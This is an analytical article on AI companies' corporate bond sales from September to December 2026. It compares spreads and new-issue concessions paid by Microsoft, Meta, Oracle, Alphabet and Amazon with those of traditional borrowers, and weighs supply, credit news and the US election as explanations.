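The split lasted, and a second one opened among the AI issuers. Hyperscalers returned to the dollar bond market on 29 October 2026, when Microsoft sold thirty-year bonds at a spread of 95 basis points. Five days later Meta, rated three steps lower, paid 220 basis points. In early November the average concession on AI issuers' bonds was more than twice that on other companies' bonds. Concessions stayed low for traditional borrowers, but their spreads seem to have widened too.

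### Twelve weeks without a hyperscaler

According to the September reports, the biggest AI issuers were selling no dollar bonds. Goldman Sachs trader Jeffrey Papai counted no AI bond sale above $3 billion in September or the first half of October, 李 reported. Papai expected October to complete the first two-month gap in such sales since the AI building boom began. The count must have covered only dollar bonds, because Amazon raised $5.76 billion from a sterling bond sale in September, as Sunil reported in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (2026).

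Average market spreads widened by only 1 basis point between mid-August and mid-October, although the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates again. Early in the two previous rounds of rate rises, which began in 2015 and 2022, spreads had widened by 27 and 15 basis points. Papai thought spreads barely widened this time mainly because AI issuers had stopped selling bonds.

Two other figures support Papai. Investment-grade funds took in $12 billion in the six weeks after the Federal Reserve's late-August conference at Jackson Hole, which was good but not exceptional for the years since 2020. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that US investment-grade sales reached a record $1.76 trillion on 26 October. They were about $1.36 trillion at the end of July. The two totals come from different counts, but they imply about $400 billion of new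 bonds in under three months. Alphabet's August sale was only $25 billion of that, so investors bought roughly $375 billion of bonds from other companies while spreads hardly moved.

That is strong evidence for the September finding that traditional borrowers could sell bonds easily at narrow spreads. The finding that AI issuers had to pay more rested on the prices of existing bonds and on sales made in the summer. Because spreads on AI bonds usually narrow when supply stops, the September gap of 37 basis points may have been smaller than it would have been in a busy month. But the large concessions of July and August might have come from a thin summer market, in which case they should have shrunk when the hyperscalers returned in the autumn.

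### Five sales in a week

Between 29 October and 4 November, four hyperscalers raised about $67 billion. The table shows spreads in basis points and peak order totals.

| Issuer and date | Size | Initial spread | Final spread | Orders | Cover ratio | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 29 October | $25bn | 40-year: 135 | 40-year: 105; 30-year: 95 | $115bn | 4.6 | at most about 21 on 30-year |
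| Oracle, 2 November | $10bn | 20-year: 360 | 20-year: about 330 (estimate) | – | – | – |
| Alphabet, 2 November | €6bn ($6.7bn) | – | – | more than €17bn | at least 2.8 | – |
| Meta, 3 November | $15bn | 30-year: 250 | 30-year: 220 | $58bn | 3.9 | – |
| Meta, 4 November | €9bn ($10.1bn) | – | – | €53bn | 5.9 | – |

李 lists Amazon among the sellers, but the five sales in the table add up to $66.8 billion without it.

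Microsoft's sale matched Alphabet's August sale in size, at $25 billion, and in peak orders, at $115 billion. Both included forty-year bonds, which Alphabet sold at a spread of 130 basis points and Microsoft at 105. Microsoft's underwriters had started at 135, about level with similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Söderlund's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026) reports that demand then let them cut the spread by 30 basis points.

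Microsoft had two advantages over its rivals. Only Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson have the top rating from both Moody's and S&P, and Brett Kozlowski of GW&K told Bloomberg that long bonds of that quality are very rare. Microsoft also expected to keep generating free cash flow until at least June 2027, while its rivals had all begun to burn cash, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). Even so, Microsoft may have paid a concession of up to 21 basis points on its thirty-year bonds.

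Oracle paid by far the most. Its twenty-year notes started at about 360 basis points, according to 智通财经's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026), and the highest coupon in the sale was 8.65%, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价* (2026). That coupon presumably belongs to the longest notes. The thirty-year Treasury yielded about 5.33% that week, judging by the price of Microsoft's old bond. If the twenty-year Treasury yielded about the same, then:

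*Oracle's twenty-year spread ≈ 8.65% − 5.33% = 3.32%, or about 330 basis points*

The average junk bond had a spread of about 324 basis points on 4 November, according to Goldman. Oracle was still rated investment grade, but it was borrowing for twenty years at a junk-bond spread. Junk bonds usually have much shorter maturities, so the comparison makes Oracle look somewhat worse than it should. On the same day, Oracle sold about $10 billion of shares at 11.2% below their last closing price (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026).

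Meta's sale is the most revealing of the five because Moody's gave the new bonds a high rating, Aa3, the lowest step of the AA category. The thirty-year spread of 220 basis points was nearly 90 more than Meta had paid in April, according to 观点网's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). That adds about $9 million a year in interest for every $1 billion of thirty-year bonds. Aon, with much lower ratings, had paid 115 in September, and SpaceX had paid 175 in June. The summer's sales did not support John Queen's remark in September that some AI issuers rated AA or A traded at BB levels, but Meta's sale makes it look less far-fetched.

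Meta also paid more on shorter bonds. Its five-year notes had a coupon of 5.85%, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), while Microsoft's, sold five days earlier at a spread of 45 basis points, had a coupon of 5.20%. If Treasury yields barely moved in between:

*Meta's five-year spread ≈ 45 + 65 = 110 basis points*

In August Alphabet had paid a spread of roughly 50 to 63 basis points on five-year bonds. Over the summer investors had charged AI issuers a premium mainly on long bonds, but by November they were charging Meta extra even on five-year bonds.

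Meta's order book showed none of this. In April, investors ordered $96 billion of Meta's bonds in a $25 billion sale, or 3.8 times the amount on offer. In November the ratio was 3.9. The underwriters also cut the spread by about 30 basis points for Microsoft and Meta, and by about the same for Oracle if the estimate above is right. The three companies still paid very different amounts.

The two euro sales followed the same pattern. Alphabet's drew more than €17 billion of orders (Kitson, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, 2026). Meta's drew €53 billion, a record for a European corporate bond sale, after the company offered a clearly higher risk premium than its peers (东方财富网, *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录*, 2026). Meta paid 1.4 times as much as Alphabet to borrow in euros, according to Ehsan (*Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*,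 2026).

### A concession of 18 and a premium of 37

Goldman's Amanda Lynam put the average new-issue concession on AI deals in early November at about 18 basis points. The average for other deals was under 7, 李 reported. AI deals had averaged about 8 since the start of 2025, so their concessions had more than doubled, which the thin August market can't explain.

The November average may be based on very few sales. Microsoft sold its bonds in October, and two of the other four hyperscaler sales were in euros. Oracle and Meta were therefore the only hyperscalers that sold dollar bonds in the first week of November, and investors had particular worries about both. A stronger company might have conceded less. But Amazon and Alphabet had each conceded about 20 on their long bonds in the summer, so November's average of 18 isn't an outlier.

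A concession of 18 can seem small next to September's spread premium of 37 basis points, but it comes on top of the premium, which the prices of the company's old bonds already include. To compare a new AI bond with another company's new bond, an investor would start with the premium and add the difference between the two concessions:

*37 + 18 − 7 = 48 basis points*

A concession can account for only a small part of a rise in borrowing costs, as Meta's thirty-year bonds show. Their spread rose from about 130 basis points in April to 220 in November. If Meta's concession was 18 points, the average for AI deals, its existing bonds were trading at a spread of about 202 just before the November sale. The fall in their price would then account for 72 points of the 90-point rise.

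Concessions can also increase the premium. If Meta's new bonds keep trading at a spread of 220 basis points, investors will mark down its older ones to match, and the next concession will start from that wider spread.

### Supply, bad news and the election

The average US investment-grade spread was about 89 basis points at the close on 4 November, 4 basis points below its March high of 93. It had widened by roughly 10 basis points in three weeks, after hardly moving for two months.

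Technology shares crashed a day after that widening, so the crash did not cause it. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the 3 November congressional elections would bring limits on data centres.

The election can explain little more. Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet launched their sales before election day, Meta sold its dollar bonds on the day, and only Meta's euro sale came after the results. Investors may have expected the Democrats to win and priced in some of the risk, but this does not appear to have hurt borrowers in general. In Lynam's averages, concessions outside AI stayed within the usual 2026 range of 4 to 8 basis points.

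The election result's effect on AI bonds is also less obvious than its effect on shares. Goldman's economists thought local bans could delay about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity, though probably not for long. A company that builds fewer data centres needs to sell fewer bonds. If the premium existed mainly because companies were selling too many bonds, the election could eventually narrow hyperscalers' spreads, while hurting their shares and the lenders to half-built sites.

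Supply remains the most likely cause of the market-wide move. Three hyperscalers sold $50 billion of dollar bonds in four trading days, much of it unexpected. Goldman had predicted that Microsoft would not need to borrow that quarter, but Microsoft sold bonds within a day. Oracle had announced a four-year financing plan on 28 October and used up its stated limit five days later. Meta said in a regulatory filing that it wanted to secure capital before competitors exhausted the available sources, which gave investors reason to expect others to hurry too.

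AI issuers' own bonds were too small a part of the index to account for the widening. Nine AI companies made up just over 6% of it, so if every other company's spread had stayed the same, theirs would have had to widen by about:

*10 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 167 basis points*

Meta's thirty-year spread had risen by only 90 basis points since April. If the nine companies' spreads rose by 50 basis points on average, they contributed 3 of the 10 basis points, and other companies' bonds accounted for the rest. A fund that needs cash for new AI bonds can sell an industrial company's old ones, so the new supply may have widened traditional borrowers' spreads too.

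But disappointing news about the companies' finances arrived at the same time. Alphabet burned $9.07 billion of cash in the third quarter, and Meta burned cash for the first time in more than a decade. In late October S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's and Broadcom's ratings because of their off-balance-sheet commitments. The spread on Microsoft's old long bond also widened by about 15 basis points during October, when there were no large AI bond sales for most of the month.

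Weaker credit now seems to explain Meta's wider spread at least as much as supply does. Meta had been out of the bond market for six months and sold $10 billion less in dollar bonds than in April, yet its spread rose by 90 basis points. Microsoft sold more dollar bonds than Meta that week, and its thirty-year spread was less than half of Meta's. European investors also charged Meta extra, although it had never sold euro bonds before and so could not have oversupplied that market.

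The price of insuring Meta's debt supports this view. A five-year CDS on Meta cost 116 basis points in late October, InternetUA reported, up from 73 in May. The spread on the five-year bonds was about 110, so the basis, which is the CDS price minus the bond spread, was roughly +6. A glut of bonds would make it negative, and in April it had ranged from 0 to −37. The bond figure is an estimate and the two prices are from different days, so the basis could easily have been zero or a little negative. Banks' hedging may also have caused some of the rise in the CDS price. Still, Meta's bonds had looked clearly cheap compared with the insurance in the spring, and by late October they no longer did.

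### Had Microsoft borrowed, and where did spreads end up?

Matt Brill's article of 30 November contradicts this account on two points. It says that Microsoft had not issued debt in 2026 and that investment-grade spreads were still "in the high-70-basis-point range".

Brill is wrong about Microsoft. A regulatory filing confirmed the sale, and Atkins recorded the new bonds' prices in trading the next day. Atkins also counted $182 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the US market by then. The $132 billion sold by July and Alphabet's $25 billion in August add up to that total only if Microsoft's $25 billion is included.

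Brill's numbers evidently stop before 29 October, which explains the mistake. His totals of $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle leave out what they sold in November. His figures for Alphabet, $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies, leave out the euro sale of 2 November and match those from the company's latest quarterly filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

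His figure for spreads probably dates from the same period, when the average was 78 or 79 basis points. It is less likely to differ because he used another index. Papai wrote in October that spreads had fallen below 13% of the total yield on investment-grade bonds, which had passed 6%. Since 13% of 6% is 78 basis points, Goldman's measure was also in the high 70s before the sales resumed.

Spreads could instead have risen to 89 and fallen again by the end of November. Lynam, however, expected them to go slightly above 93 by early December. Of the two figures, only Goldman's 89 has a firm date, 4 November, which was before technology shares fell. Brill's claim that heavy supply had not affected the broader market therefore describes the pause better than the weeks that followed.

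### Borrowing after the sell-off

AI issuers could still raise money after 5 November. A week later, Alphabet's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew early orders of about $5 billion, including some from the banks arranging the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). On 20 November, Alphabet raised C$6 billion ($4.19 billion) in Canada, according to Reuters's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Borrowing abroad let the company keep its promise to sell bonds in the United States only twice a year, but it also means these sales can't show what American investors would have charged.

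Amazon chose a different kind of debt, pricing $13 billion of convertible bonds on 1 December. Investors can exchange these bonds for shares if the share price rises far enough, so they accept less interest. The rate is only 0.75%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Amazon also planned to spend about $1.39 billion on contracts to protect existing shareholders from dilution. Over the bonds' life of just over three years, those contracts cost about 3.4% of the amount borrowed each year, which brings the total annual cost to roughly 4.2%. The low interest rate therefore doesn't show that the AI premium had disappeared.

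### What Goldman expected for 2027

By 4 November the five hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds in all currencies in 2026, more than the roughly $262 billion that Goldman's earlier forecast had implied for the whole year. Lynam said they exceeded it because their combined free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter and some had borrowed early for 2027, knowing the market might not stay open.

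Goldman raised its 2027 forecast from $420 billion to $440 billion, and still expected another $300 billion for data-centre projects. It should have lowered the forecast if early borrowing were the main reason, so Lynam evidently thought that the companies would need more debt overall. But the new forecast implies slower growth, about 49% from the $296 billion already sold, compared with 60% in the earlier one.

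Lynam expected spreads to end 2026 slightly narrower than in early November, mainly because companies sell few bonds in December. Goldman had begun to prefer BBB bonds to those rated A or AA. This was still a bet on riskier companies, but with AI issuers making up about a third of the AA index, it had also become a way to own less AI debt.
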